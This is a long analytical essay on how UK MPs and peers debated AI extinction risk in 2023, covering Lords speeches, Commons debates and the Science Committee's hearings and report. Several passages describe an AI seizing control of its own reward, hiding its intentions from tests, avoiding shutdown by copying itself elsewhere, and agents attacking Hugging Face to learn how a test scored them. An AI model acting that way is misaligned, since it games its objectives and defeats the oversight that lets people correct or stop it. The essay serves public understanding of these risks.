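### Lord St John on narrow and general AI

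Lord St John of Bletso, a Crossbencher who had served on the Lords AI committee of 2017–18, said he found the researchers' survey alarming but did not share its alarmism. He saw no existential threat "while the focus is on narrow AI", which performs one kind of task, such as recognising faces or recommending films. He said general AI "remains a theoretical concept".

His claim about narrow AI is plausible if "existential" is meant strictly. A system that only reads medical scans will not take over the world. But a narrow system can still help people cause a catastrophe. Lord Anderson of Ipswich had said in the same debate that someone could instruct a tool for discovering medicines to look for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. They would still have to cope with false leads and make the molecule. A chemical attack would fall far short of extinction, but it could kill a great many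 people without any general AI.

The more important problem is St John's condition that the focus stays on narrow AI, which already no longer held by July 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said openly that they were trying to build AGI, and ChatGPT could write essays, computer code and legal letters with the same model. That did not make it as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, but it did not fit the old description of narrow AI either. Londesborough used the term AGI so loosely that he expected it to write and deliver his speeches "soon".

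General AI was theoretical in 2023, in the sense that nobody had built it. The atomic bomb was also theoretical in August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that one might be possible. The United States used two of them six years later. Many theoretical machines never work, so the comparison does not prove that general AI is coming. But St John needed a reason to think that it was impossible or very distant, and he said only that it was "accepted that AI will never be able to replace humans". AI researchers' answers to the 2022 survey showed that they had not accepted this.

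His position is easier to defend as a claim about urgency. If AGI did not exist and nobody knew how to build it, Parliament had some time to prepare, and he used his speech to ask for better-trained regulators and closer coordination between departments. But he also thought a moratorium was impossible, which gave him more reason to care where the work would lead.

### Lord Giddens and the institutions of science

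Lord Giddens, a Labour peer and sociologist, said he did "not wholly agree" with Geoffrey Hinton's view that generative AI was an existential threat to humanity. He accepted that machines might replicate human consciousness and in some sense improve on it. But he argued that "the whole structure of science depends on social institutions", and said, "We cannot simply replace that by machines."

He did not develop the point, though its first half is surely right. A scientific result becomes knowledge because other people check it, repeat it, teach it and build on it. Universities, journals and funding bodies organise this work. One brilliant program would not reproduce these institutions, so it would not replace the whole of science overnight.

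This argument does not show that humans are safe from AI. An AI could harm us by using what science has already published, without replacing science, just as a terrorist can make a pathogen without replacing medicine.

A better argument based on Giddens's idea is that AI depends on people to make its chips, generate its electricity and repair its data centres, so an AI that killed everybody would soon stop running. A system that planned well and aimed to keep running would have reason to keep people alive, at least until robots could do this work. This makes deliberate extermination less likely in the near future, but it offers no protection against a system that causes a disaster by accident or does not aim to survive. Nor would it prevent an AI from taking control of people whose labour it needed.

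Giddens also expected "a progressive merging of human beings and intelligent machines" and did not "see much of a way back". He did not present this as a disaster, and it need not be one. But if people gradually and permanently handed their important decisions to machines, and the machines decided badly, humanity could lose its prospects even if people and their institutions survived. That would be an existential catastrophe under the strict definition, so Giddens's forecast does not rule out the danger he was playing down.

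### Baroness Stowell and the distraction argument

When Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications Committee, announced its inquiry into language models, she said that "scaremongering about the future" should not distract the House from the opportunities and risks that AI already presented. She wanted to separate hype from reality and work out which controls the country needed now. She did not try to show that extinction was impossible.

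Her point about "big tech bros" was that it was convenient for them "that so few people understand what is going on", not that predictions of doom suited them. She was equally suspicious of the "rosy outlook" that technology companies offered. She also warned that firms with too much power might release technologies "they cannot control", a fear similar to Fairfax's.

Her argument has some force because Parliament's time is limited. Ministers, officials and regulators can read only so many briefings, and time spent on superintelligence leaves less for the news publishers and artists whose work AI companies were using without payment, a subject she raised herself. But this counts against discussing extinction only if the discussion displaces something more valuable.

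There was little sign in the chamber that talk of extinction was displacing other concerns. Of the 28 peers who spoke on 24 July, only Fairfax gave most of his speech to extinction. Others covered hospitals, copyright, weapons, journalism and jobs. Some remedies also address both extinction and other harms, since a regulator with enough expertise to examine a powerful model for dangerous abilities could also examine it for bias. Talk of extinction might still have displaced other work in Whitehall, where a few officials had to prepare a summit and a regulatory system at the same time, but Stowell offered no evidence that it did.

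The argument also doesn't show how much attention extinction deserves, because that depends on how likely it is. Time spent on an imaginary danger is wasted, but a few hours of debate is very little if there is a real chance that everyone will die. Stowell assumed that the risk was remote or exaggerated, which is the point she and Fairfax disagreed about.

### Accusations of commercial motive

Fairfax accused the sceptics of talking their own book, that is, of promoting opinions that served their financial interests. He named nobody, saying only that "they know who they are".

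Fairfax's charge does not fit the doubters in the chamber well. Stowell wanted to prevent a few technology companies from concentrating power, and neither she, Giddens nor St John mentioned a financial interest in AI in their speeches. Viscount Chandos, who took the existential risk seriously, did mention an interest, as a trustee of a charitable foundation whose endowment included funds with holdings in advanced AI companies. Fairfax may have been thinking of people outside Parliament.

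Skidelsky's joke about Frankensteins made a similar accusation against the other side, since it implied that the technologists' remorse was insincere. Neither accusation settles whether the people accused were right, because having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Their word alone is weak evidence, though, since someone with a motive might say the same thing whether or not it was true.

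Tobacco companies had an obvious reason to deny that smoking caused lung cancer. Scientists established that it did by comparing smokers with non-smokers, and the result did not depend on the companies' motives. Similarly, anyone can check Millar's claims about hardware against the growth of computing power without asking who would gain if he were right.

A company's motives matter more when nobody else can check its claims. If a company says that an unreleased model is safe but keeps its test results secret, Parliament has reason to be suspicious, and it should be just as suspicious if the company says that the model is too dangerous for its rivals to build. Independent audits would reduce the need to trust either claim. Fairfax asked for third-party audits, which were also among the proposals that Skidelsky had called very sensible.

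## Members who put present harms or smaller catastrophes first

Many members who spoke about AI in 2023 neither predicted human extinction nor dismissed it. Some focused on harm AI was already doing, mostly to workers and to people misjudged by automated systems. Others thought AI could cause a disaster as bad as a pandemic but doubted that machines would take over.

### Dawn Butler on automated discrimination

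Dawn Butler, a Labour MP and former computer programmer, told the Commons on 29 June that the country would be "automating discrimination" if it did not take AI's risks seriously. She said that a system learns the prejudices in its data, and that people then accept its answers because it is easy. Her examples, in the transcript on Streetguide, included a program for finding future chief executives that picked only men, and passport software that told a disabled applicant their eyes were closed. She also objected to the body mass index, which a nineteenth-century astronomer devised to describe the average man. She said that if developers built it into medical AI, it would be too late in ten or twenty years to point out that it had always been unfair to women, Asian men and black people.

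Butler and Greg Clark disagreed about the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system. Clark said a rigorous study by the National Physical Laboratory had found no evidence of racial bias. She replied that the force's own report did find bias, and that the results were "86% incorrect".

A figure like hers can be true of a system that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on a watch list. The system spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else, which makes about 50 false alerts. About 85% of its alerts are then wrong, even though it correctly ignored 99.95% of the people not on the list. Neither percentage shows whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one race. The laboratory found no significant difference by race at the stricter settings it tested, but more false alerts for black people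 at looser ones, so Clark and Butler each had some support.

MPs could use data in this argument, which is a good reason to put present harms first. Somebody can count the false alerts, change the setting and count again, but nobody can run a test like that for extinction.

Jo Gideon, a Conservative, described an AI tool that the Dutch tax authorities had used to look for childcare benefit fraud. She said its mistakes had financially ruined innocent families, that the state had taken thousands of children into custody, and that officials could not tell the victims how the system had reached its decisions.

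Butler wanted legally binding rules, a digital Bill of Rights and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. She did not mention extinction, which suggests that it was not her priority but does not show that she thought it impossible.

### Darren Jones in May and June

Labour's Darren Jones said more about extreme risk in May than in June. On 22 May he led an adjournment debate, a short debate at the end of a day's sitting in which a backbencher raises a subject and a minister replies. He divided AI into four types (House of Commons, *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework*, 2023). The most advanced would be aware of its own existence and at least as capable as a human. He said, "Thankfully, as far as I am aware, those machines do not exist today."

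He did not say what such a machine might do. His category also combines self-awareness with capability, but an AI could plan better than any general without being aware of anything. The absence of self-aware machines is therefore not very reassuring.

Jones then ranked the risks of the AI that did exist:

- Low: tools that find things on the internet or book a restaurant.
- Medium: systems that can do the work of a junior solicitor or a journalist.
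- High: facial recognition that wrongly identifies someone as a criminal, faked recordings that interfere with elections, and language models that help a terrorist build a bomb or create new cyber threats.

He had already asked ministers on 3 May about elections, according to LBC's *MPs raise concerns about AI 'explosion'* (2023). His top level covers both a wrongful arrest and a terrorist bombing, because he defined it by the kind of interest at stake, national security or human rights, rather than by how many people could be hurt. That level would not help a regulator decide which of the two to deal with first.

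His proposal for the most advanced systems was more specific than most members' that year. In April he had written to ministers asking them to bring together countries, chiefly the United States, Canada and, as far as possible, China, to test such systems safely. He doubted that existing international bodies could build shared testing facilities, and he wanted safeguards in place before "a tragedy or scandal". Paul Scully, the minister, replied with a long list of investments and international memberships, including £100 million for a taskforce that would work partly on safety, but he did not take up the idea of shared testing facilities.

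Eight days later the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. When Jones spoke again on 29 June, he concentrated on work and did not mention terrorists or self-aware machines. He warned that AI would affect journalists, lawyers and public sector managers, and that universal credit, the main welfare benefit, fell far short of their mortgages and rents. He asked whether big technology companies would pay the benefits of workers they had made redundant, and answered, "Of course not." He wanted workers to share the gains through better pay and fewer working days.

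Someone had recently asked him whether he feared that technology would create a world of despair for his children. He told the House he was "more worried about the effects of climate change", because people had known about its causes since the 1970s and had done nothing, whereas there was still time to shape AI. He was comparing how well politicians had responded to the two problems, not how much harm each could do. If his complaint about climate change was delay, it also supports acting early on the worst risks of AI.

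According to Westminster Brief, a member in a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 cited House of Commons Library research that data centres used 2.5% of Britain's electricity and might use four times as much power by 2030.

### Labour's front bench

Alex Davies-Jones closed the June debate for the opposition. She said that Labour recognised "the concerns about risks, from the immediate to the existential", and that these needed careful handling. She then complained that the White Paper failed to cover the basics, and she didn't return to existential risk. She called the government's approach "hurt first, fix later" and talked about jobs, digital skills and help for new companies. She finished with slow broadband, which she introduced as perhaps the most important subject.

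Labour's official position on human extinction in that debate was therefore a single phrase. But Davies-Jones also asked whether the government would regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies build other products on. Nearly everyone who worried about extinction was worried about those systems and wanted them regulated, though she did not give extinction as a reason.

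### Baroness Primarolo and the Bishop of Oxford

In the Lords on 24 July, Baroness Primarolo, a Labour peer, said that the hype and worry about AI left out people whose lives it was already changing. Her examples, from the Trades Union Congress, were Amazon workers in Coventry who earned £10.50 an hour and had to meet targets they could never know, Royal Mail staff who compared carrying handheld devices to being constantly tracked, and performers who found that AI was reproducing their voices and faces (Parallel Parliament).

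Primarolo argued for listening to workers today by recalling how, forty years earlier, scientists, doctors and the public had worked out what research on human embryos they would accept. She did not claim that Parliament could do exactly the same for AI, and the timetable is discouraging, because Parliament did not legislate until 1990, six years after Mary Warnock's committee of inquiry reported. But the law banned growing an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, which no scientist could then do and nobody came close to doing until 2016. It is therefore also a good precedent for limiting a dangerous ability before anyone has it.

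The Bishop of Oxford told the House that the main question was ethical, because risk assessment and regulation both had to rest on ethics. He quoted Pope John Paul II's 1979 warning that humanity might destroy itself with its own technology, in a disaster that would make every earlier catastrophe seem to fade. But most of the dangers he himself listed were closer to Butler's, including unchallenged bias, inequality, less fulfilling work and "human enslavement to algorithms".

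Ethics has to come first when people disagree about what counts as harm. A bank cannot test whether its lending software is fair until somebody decides what fairness means. Settling the ethics first matters less for extinction, because hardly anyone needs a new ethical framework to oppose it. The open question is how likely it is. The Bishop also asked ministers to commit to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. People usually invoke it when the harm would be irreversible, so it also supports Lord Fairfax's position.

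He complained that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had set up five years earlier to study such questions, seemed to have "slipped ever further" from ministers' thinking. Viscount Camrose assured him that the government still worked with the centre, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023). In September the government disbanded the centre's advisory board, and the following February it renamed the centre.

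### Lord Rees and failing networks

Lord Rees of Ludlow, the Astronomer Royal, had helped to found a centre at Cambridge for studying existential risk. Unlike Fairfax, he said that talk of human extinction "may be scaremongering". But he thought the misuse or malfunction of AI was "certainly a potential societal threat on the scale of a pandemic", which makes it a catastrophic risk in the strict sense.

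He was less afraid of a takeover by superintelligence than of dependence on connected networks. He said that if the electricity grid, satellite navigation or the internet failed, the breakdown could spread around the world. A power cut can stop phones and card payments, which makes it harder to organise fuel and repair crews and so delays the return of power.

A year later, an incident that did not involve AI partly tested this idea. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many doctors' surgeries in England lost access to patient records. Rees was right that a single software error could disrupt unrelated services in many countries within hours. But engineers restored most of the computers within days, so a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic would also require something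 to prevent the repair.

Rees wanted developers to test new algorithms as thoroughly as drug companies test medicines. Such testing would help with a product that is dangerous by itself, but less with the failure he feared most, because two systems can each pass their tests and still bring each other down once connected. Spare capacity and staff who can work without the computers would protect better against that failure.

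Rees ended by asking whether people should worry "more about maverick artificial intelligence than about real stupidity". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse a stronger version of this argument, which holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so society should deal with those failings and need not spend much on superintelligence. They reply that people may have to study the extreme cases to learn which failings matter most, and that nobody has shown why society cannot do both. Rees himself said it was still unclear whether machines would achieve superintelligence, but he did not go so far as to say it deserved no attention.

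### Lord Anderson and the misuse of drug discovery

Lord Anderson of Ipswich, a Crossbencher and barrister who had just reviewed Britain's surveillance law for the government, based his warning about drug-discovery tools on an experiment. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2022 researchers showed that a model designed to create medicines could be used to identify thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Anderson said the researchers had published "after some agonising".

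This evidence is stronger than any offered in the debate for a machine takeover, because somebody had demonstrated the first step, though not the later ones, and because it requires no assumption about a machine's goals. Swoboda and colleagues add that similar methods might one day help someone design a more lethal and infectious pathogen. They count misuse as one of the two main routes to extinction, so a member who doubted that machines would take over had not ruled out extinction.

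Anderson's remedy was to let the intelligence agencies use AI more freely. He thought the law made it too hard for them to work with large datasets in which people had little or no expectation of privacy, and he wanted a lighter regime, subject to a judge's approval.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Nature*'s editors made the best-known version of the charge in a June 2023 editorial, telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. They thought "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive, according to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosophical paper on public arguments about risk. Baroness Stowell raised a similar worry in the Lords in July 2023.

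*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how a focus on distant dangers might crowd out attention to present harms. By drawing attention to these dangers, companies can avoid awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. They can also appear to welcome regulation while keeping it away from the less powerful products they already sell.

A fall in present harms' share of the discussion does not prove that talk of extinction drew attention away from them. Suppose Parliament spends ten hours on AI one year, all of them on present harms, and forty hours the next, ten of them on extinction. The share for present harms has fallen from 100% to 75%, but the time spent on them has tripled. In this example, the charge is true only if members would have spent more than thirty hours on present harms had nobody mentioned extinction. Nobody can observe that directly, but a researcher could look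 for a drop in questions, staff or spending on bias and surveillance just after extinction reached the headlines, and check whether the same drop occurred in places where people had ignored the headlines.

The main published test of whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms studied the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain. A control group saw no headlines, and the other participants each saw five about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter.

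Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

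One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. A third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, found no such effect. But only the second experiment included British participants, so the result is worth testing again in Britain.

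The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or fraud, but they are much weaker evidence about Parliament. Participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas an MP with ten minutes to speak has to leave something out. They also read headlines chosen by the researchers, while a newspaper with room for one story about AI must decide which danger to cover. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

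The evidence from politics is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples show that politicians could still act on present harms, but not whether they would otherwise have done more. One of the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer.

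In Britain, the best evidence that concern about catastrophic risk crowds out present harms is the Bletchley summit. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unexpected advances and loss of control, and the fourth with harms to society such as bias and election interference. Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. This only partly answers the objection, because the same few companies sell their systems in many countries, so bias and surveillance can be international problems too.

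The Bishop described a long decline at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that had begun well before the spring of 2023, so extinction headlines cannot have started it, though they may have made it easier to ignore. Present harms also stayed in the news. The Press Association's story on the Commons debate, published by LBC as *Dawn Butler* (2023), put her warning about discrimination in the headline.

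### Rules that could serve both

*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that responsible regulation must address both kinds of danger, and recommends a coordinated approach so that specialists do not work separately and inefficiently. Its author used to be academic director of the Cambridge centre that Rees helped to found.

Jones's shared testing facility could test models for both dangerous abilities and bias. The tests differ, but they require access to the same model and many of the same experts. Compulsory accident reporting would help in a similar way, because a regulator could learn from a small failure before a larger one occurred.

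Other rules serve only one purpose. A law that covers only the largest models will not cover facial recognition cameras or the software that sets warehouse targets, because neither needs a frontier model. A right for workers to know their targets would help the people Primarolo described, but it would not stop anyone from designing a pathogen. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs, for example when developers spend effort on removing bias from training data, which would do nothing to make a superintelligence safe.

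Sometimes a measure against one danger makes the other worse. In 2024, Parliament passed a version of Anderson's lighter regime for intelligence datasets. Better access to data may help the agencies find someone planning a chemical attack, but it also lets the state hold and analyse more information about innocent people. Butler had asked the police to delete innocent people's faces from their database. Parliament would have to decide how much privacy to give up for protection against an attack, however much time it gave to each danger.

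## The Commons Science Committee's inquiry

When the Science Committee opened its inquiry in October 2022, it asked which bodies should regulate AI, whether the law was fit for purpose and what Britain could learn from other countries, according to Burges Salmon's *MPs inquiry into artificial intelligence governance in the UK*. None of its opening questions mentioned catastrophe or extinction.

These questions were broad enough for witnesses to raise the subject themselves. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, co-wrote a submission about "extreme risks" calling for more anticipatory regulation, according to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*. Two Oxford researchers, Michael Cohen and Maike Osborne, used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in their written evidence. The committee invited Cohen and Osborne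 to its first public hearing, so its members heard about human extinction two months before the pause letter and four months before the Center for AI Safety's statement.

### The hearing of 25 January 2023

Greg Clark began by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had suggested for the inquiry, on ethics and transparency, jobs and the economy, and how to encourage innovation while protecting the public. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the clerks thought the chatbot had probably found the committee's terms of reference and repeated them. It could not have done so, because it had no web access at the time and its training data ended in 2021, so these were more likely just the usual questions about AI.

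The transcript lists Osborne, a professor of machine learning, as Michael, but her college, Exeter College, Oxford, calls her Maike in *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks*. She started with bias, privacy and lost jobs, and said that AI was still very far from human intelligence. She said ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper using only scissors and a sticking plaster, because its training data did not include that use of a plaster.

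Dawn Butler asked Osborne about bias. Osborne replied with a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that rescued a child from the Seine and was rewarded with a steak. The dog was soon rescuing children every other day, and it turned out to be pushing them in. Osborne said AI has the same fault, since it pursues the goals people state, which may not be the goals they want. A recruitment program that rejects women and a superintelligence that ignores human welfare could both be examples. Butler said she was "very worried and nervous about AI for that reason".

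The remark that reached the newspapers came in answer to a question about everyday life. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked Cohen, a doctoral student, what risks AI posed to its users and to people who came across it day to day, and how to reduce them. He replied that superhuman AI, by which he meant AI that could do almost any task better than people, carried a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". His argument had four steps:

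1. People train an AI much as they train a dog, by rewarding it when it does what they want.
2. A system that plans well enough may find a way to control the reward directly, like a dog that discovers the treat cupboard.
3. People would try to stop it, so a system able to overpower them would have a reason to do so.
4. It would then use as much energy as it could to protect its supply of reward, and leave none for us.

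The second step is the most disputed. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes what a system does without necessarily becoming its goal. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but most people have other goals. But Stuart Russell's argument about badly chosen goals would still apply to a system with a goal other than reward.

The fourth step depends on the system never having a reason to stop. If each extra power station slightly lowered the chance that somebody would cut off its reward, a system that cared about nothing else would keep acquiring more. A system that was satisfied with being 99.9% safe, or that also cared about people, would stop much sooner. Cohen, Osborne and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had listed the argument's assumptions in a 2022 paper, including that the system would plan rationally when it was uncertain about the world and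 that it could experiment with its own reward without losing much.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents came some way towards the treat cupboard when they attacked Hugging Face, largely to find out how a test was scoring them. This is evidence for the second step, at least for some systems, but not for the third, because the agents did not overpower anyone.

### What the MPs made of it

When Crouch said Cohen had implied that nobody could reduce the risk, he replied that it could be reduced. He wanted to ban one class of system, agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. AI that only made predictions or imitated people would stay legal, and he thought it could still produce enormous wealth. Parliament would also not have to agree on a single definition of AI, which Osborne thought nobody would ever find.

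The proposal has become harder to apply since 2023 because companies now take language models that have learned to imitate human writing and train them further by rewarding them for completing long tasks. Under a rule that separates imitators from planners, a single product would count as both.

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired the all-party parliamentary group on AI, compared Cohen's account to the plot of "Terminator" and asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen agreed that this was possible today, but said that a system much cleverer than humans would avoid raising suspicion while it could still be unplugged, and might first copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this an unrealistic scenario and asked him not to go further "down that rabbit hole". When Metcalfe suggested checking that a system gave repeatable results, Cohen said that tests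 would do little to reveal whether it was going to do something catastrophic. He did not explain why, but a system that was hiding its intentions would behave well in the tests.

Aaron Bell, another Conservative, asked whether this was like the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might accidentally end the universe. Cohen said academics had looked closely at both fears, and only the one about AI had survived. He didn't explain why. Cosmic rays with more energy than CERN's collisions have been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, which gave physicists a natural experiment that has no equivalent for superhuman AI.

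Osborne told Bell that "the bleak scenario is realistic" because AI was an attempt to reproduce the intelligence that had made humans dangerous to other species, such as the dodo. Osborne hoped that countries might regulate AI as they had regulated nuclear weapons. Neither witness claimed to know when the danger would come. Cohen thought there was a small chance that it would come within five years and some chance that it would take more than sixty.

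Osborne was confident that for at least five years AI was unlikely to compete with people at leadership, negotiation or persuasion. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven weeks later. But in an experiment that Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it was given a few facts about the people it was debating, such as their age and politics.

Bell also doubted that any rule could work, because it would have to be global and some people might ignore it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that killed everyone when pressed. Cohen said there would be no space race to reach it if everybody understood what it did.

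This works only if governments are nearly certain that the button is deadly. Suppose a government thinks pressing it has a probability *p* of killing everyone, values dominance at *D*, and counts extinction as a loss of *L*. Pressing is then worth (1 − *p*)*D* − *pL*, which is positive whenever *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *L*). A reckless government that considered extinction only nine times as bad as dominance is good would press at any probability below 10%. AI researchers' estimates range from well below that figure to well above it, so two such governments could take expert advice and reach opposite decisions. A government that expected its rival to press anyway would have even less reason to hold back. Cohen did say that a shared understanding had to come first, but reaching one is most of the problem.

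Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative and a biologist by training, looked to ecology for a solution. Living things restrain one another because they compete for resources, so she asked whether regulators could make an AI aware that it depended on electricity and maintenance, and therefore on us. Cohen doubted that anyone could write such a rule. He also said that an advanced enough system would realise without being told that a power cut threatened its goals and would "start to be concerned about that". A system that knew of its dependence would also have a motive to secure its own power supply. Fletcher told the next panel that Britain needed to embrace the opportunity of AI "despite some of the apocalyptic things".

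### How the press reported it

The Independent reported that researchers had warned MPs of human extinction and advised them to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Osborne had been more tentative, saying that "perhaps we could arrive at similar frameworks" if countries came to see the dangers as comparable.

The most dramatic quotation in the coverage doesn't match the transcript. The Week's round-up, *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’*, used it in the headline, and *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023), from the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, repeated it the day after the hearing. When Clark asked Osborne what she meant by an arms race, she said that a technology built to eliminate the competition might not stop there and "perhaps eliminates all human life". The meaning is close, but she was raising a possibility at the end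 of an answer about military and commercial rivalry.

Computer Weekly led with that rivalry and with her warning that big technology companies were willing to drop safeguards to keep up with one another. This was arguably the better story, because she had evidence for it. She told the committee that Google had publicly said it would recalibrate the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI tools because of pressure from OpenAI.

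### The technology companies on 22 February

Four weeks later the committee questioned Hugh Milward of Microsoft, Jen Gennai of Google and Adrian Joseph of BT (transcript in House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Bell took the chair because Clark was taking his own bill through another committee. Metcalfe was less impatient than he had been in January. He said an AI might decide that "we are the problem" and remove people from the loop because they were hampering the task they had set it. He asked whether anyone was working to prevent this, so that legislators would know what guidance to give.

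Metcalfe had asked about a system that evades human control, but none of the three who replied said whether such a system was possible. Milward recommended a set of lasting principles like those Mary Warnock had drawn up for embryo research. Gennai described exercises in which Google's staff imagined future scenarios, and Joseph praised the government's plan to regulate sector by sector.

Fletcher asked again, this time about Cohen's category of long-term planning algorithms, and what would happen if one that was told to cure climate change decided to get rid of cows or people. Milward said, "I do not know what a long-term planning algorithm is," and added that Microsoft was certainly not developing one. Joseph knew of none at BT. Both may have been right about their own products at the time, but Microsoft had just invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which was openly trying to build AGI.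 Two days after the hearing, OpenAI published a plan acknowledging that a misaligned superintelligence could do the world grievous harm.

Gennai gave the fullest answer. She said she did not share the worry that AI could get out of control, because humans set its objective, choose its data and monitor it. But setting the objective does not guarantee the intended result. In Osborne's example of the dog, the people of Paris had chosen the objective and handed over the steak themselves, and they still got the wrong result until somebody investigated. Gennai's point about monitoring is stronger, since investigation did catch the dog, but monitoring is reassuring only as long as people can understand what the system is doing and stop it. Cohen thought they might lose both abilities.

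The companies also had a different idea of how to make AI safe. After a journalist got disturbing replies from Microsoft's new chatbot, Milward told Bell that the company could learn only by letting people use the product and correcting it quickly. That approach is sensible for a rude chatbot, but it cannot work for a mistake that causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct it.

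Two academics, Dame Wendy Hall of Southampton and Sir Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford, gave evidence after the companies. Bell asked them whether big technology firms were taking the risks seriously enough. Shadbolt was encouraged that the firms were alert to the issues. Hall mostly argued instead that Britain needed its own large language model and should "keep our foot on the accelerator". Neither discussed extinction, though Shadbolt thought it worth learning from the severe testing that aircraft software has to pass. Fletcher suggested a set of commandments for AI, starting with "thou shalt not kill", and invited them to submit more in writing.

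MPs heard an unbalanced debate across the two hearings. In January, both witnesses on the first panel thought extinction was a realistic danger, while the second panel, from a trade association and a healthcare company, talked about productivity and cancer scans. In February, the company witnesses were not worried but had not prepared for the question. The committee did not put Cohen's argument to an expert who had studied and rejected it, so Metcalfe and Fletcher had to test it themselves.

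### Clark's speech and the twelve challenges

Clark told the Commons on 29 June that much of the talk of catastrophe was "in advance of any known pathway". He had already heard Cohen describe a four-step pathway at the January hearing. Clark was right if "known" means demonstrated, because nobody had shown that a real system would follow those steps. But a backbencher who had missed the hearing could easily have thought that nobody had proposed a pathway at all.

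He then discussed the problems he thought governments had to solve, which did not include extinction. Three weeks later, on 19 July, his committee agreed an interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), and published it on 31 August. It listed twelve challenges, the last of which was "The Existential challenge". The table shows where each subject had come up before.

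| Position | Challenge | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bias | The inquiry's original concerns, both hearings and Clark's speech |
| 2 | Privacy | Osborne in January |
| 3 | Misrepresentation | Shadbolt in February, on deepfakes |
| 4 | Access to data | Shadbolt in February |
| 5 | Access to computing power | Shadbolt in February, on universities falling behind |
| 6 | Black box | The inquiry's original concerns, both hearings and Clark's speech |
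| 7 | Open source | Shadbolt in February |
| 8 | Intellectual property and copyright | Hall in February |
| 9 | Liability | Written evidence from the Trades Union Congress and DeepMind |
| 10 | Employment | Osborne and Metcalfe in January |
| 11 | International coordination | Graham Stringer and Bell in January |
| 12 | Existential | Cohen and Osborne in January |

The committee made bias its first challenge and black boxes its sixth. Clark had described both to the House, but the committee was more careful than he had been about the National Physical Laboratory's study of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition. It quoted the laboratory's Tony Mansfield, who believed the police had not been using the easier settings at which the system showed bias. It also quoted the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which said it had seen documents showing that the force had often used such settings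 in 2017 and 2018.

The existential challenge is in the report but was missing from Clark's speech on 29 June. This may be because Clark was speaking for himself, while the report was meant to summarise what witnesses had told a committee of eleven members, including Bell, Crouch, Fletcher and Metcalfe, who had all asked about the danger. New evidence doesn't explain the difference, since the most recent source the committee cited on the subject was an article published the day Clark spoke, and the most important testimony was already five months old.

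The committee also wanted its challenges to form the basis for discussion at the AI safety summit that Sunak had announced in June. The list would have made a poor agenda if it had left out the risk most closely associated with the summit, although nothing in the report shows that the committee included the risk for this reason.

The two positions were also closer than they appear from the headings, because Clark had not ruled out extinction and the committee did not call it likely.

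### The wording and the evidence for it

The committee wrote in its summary that "some people think that AI is a major threat to human life" and that "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security". It did not attribute any of the other eleven challenges to "some people". For example, it wrote that AI "can introduce or perpetuate" bias.

Protections for national security don't fit the problem very well. They might stop a terrorist or a hostile state from using AI to make a weapon, but they would do less about the danger Cohen had described, in which a company with good intentions builds a system and loses control of it. His proposal to ban long-term planning agents would have addressed that danger, but it does not appear in the committee's discussion of the existential challenge.

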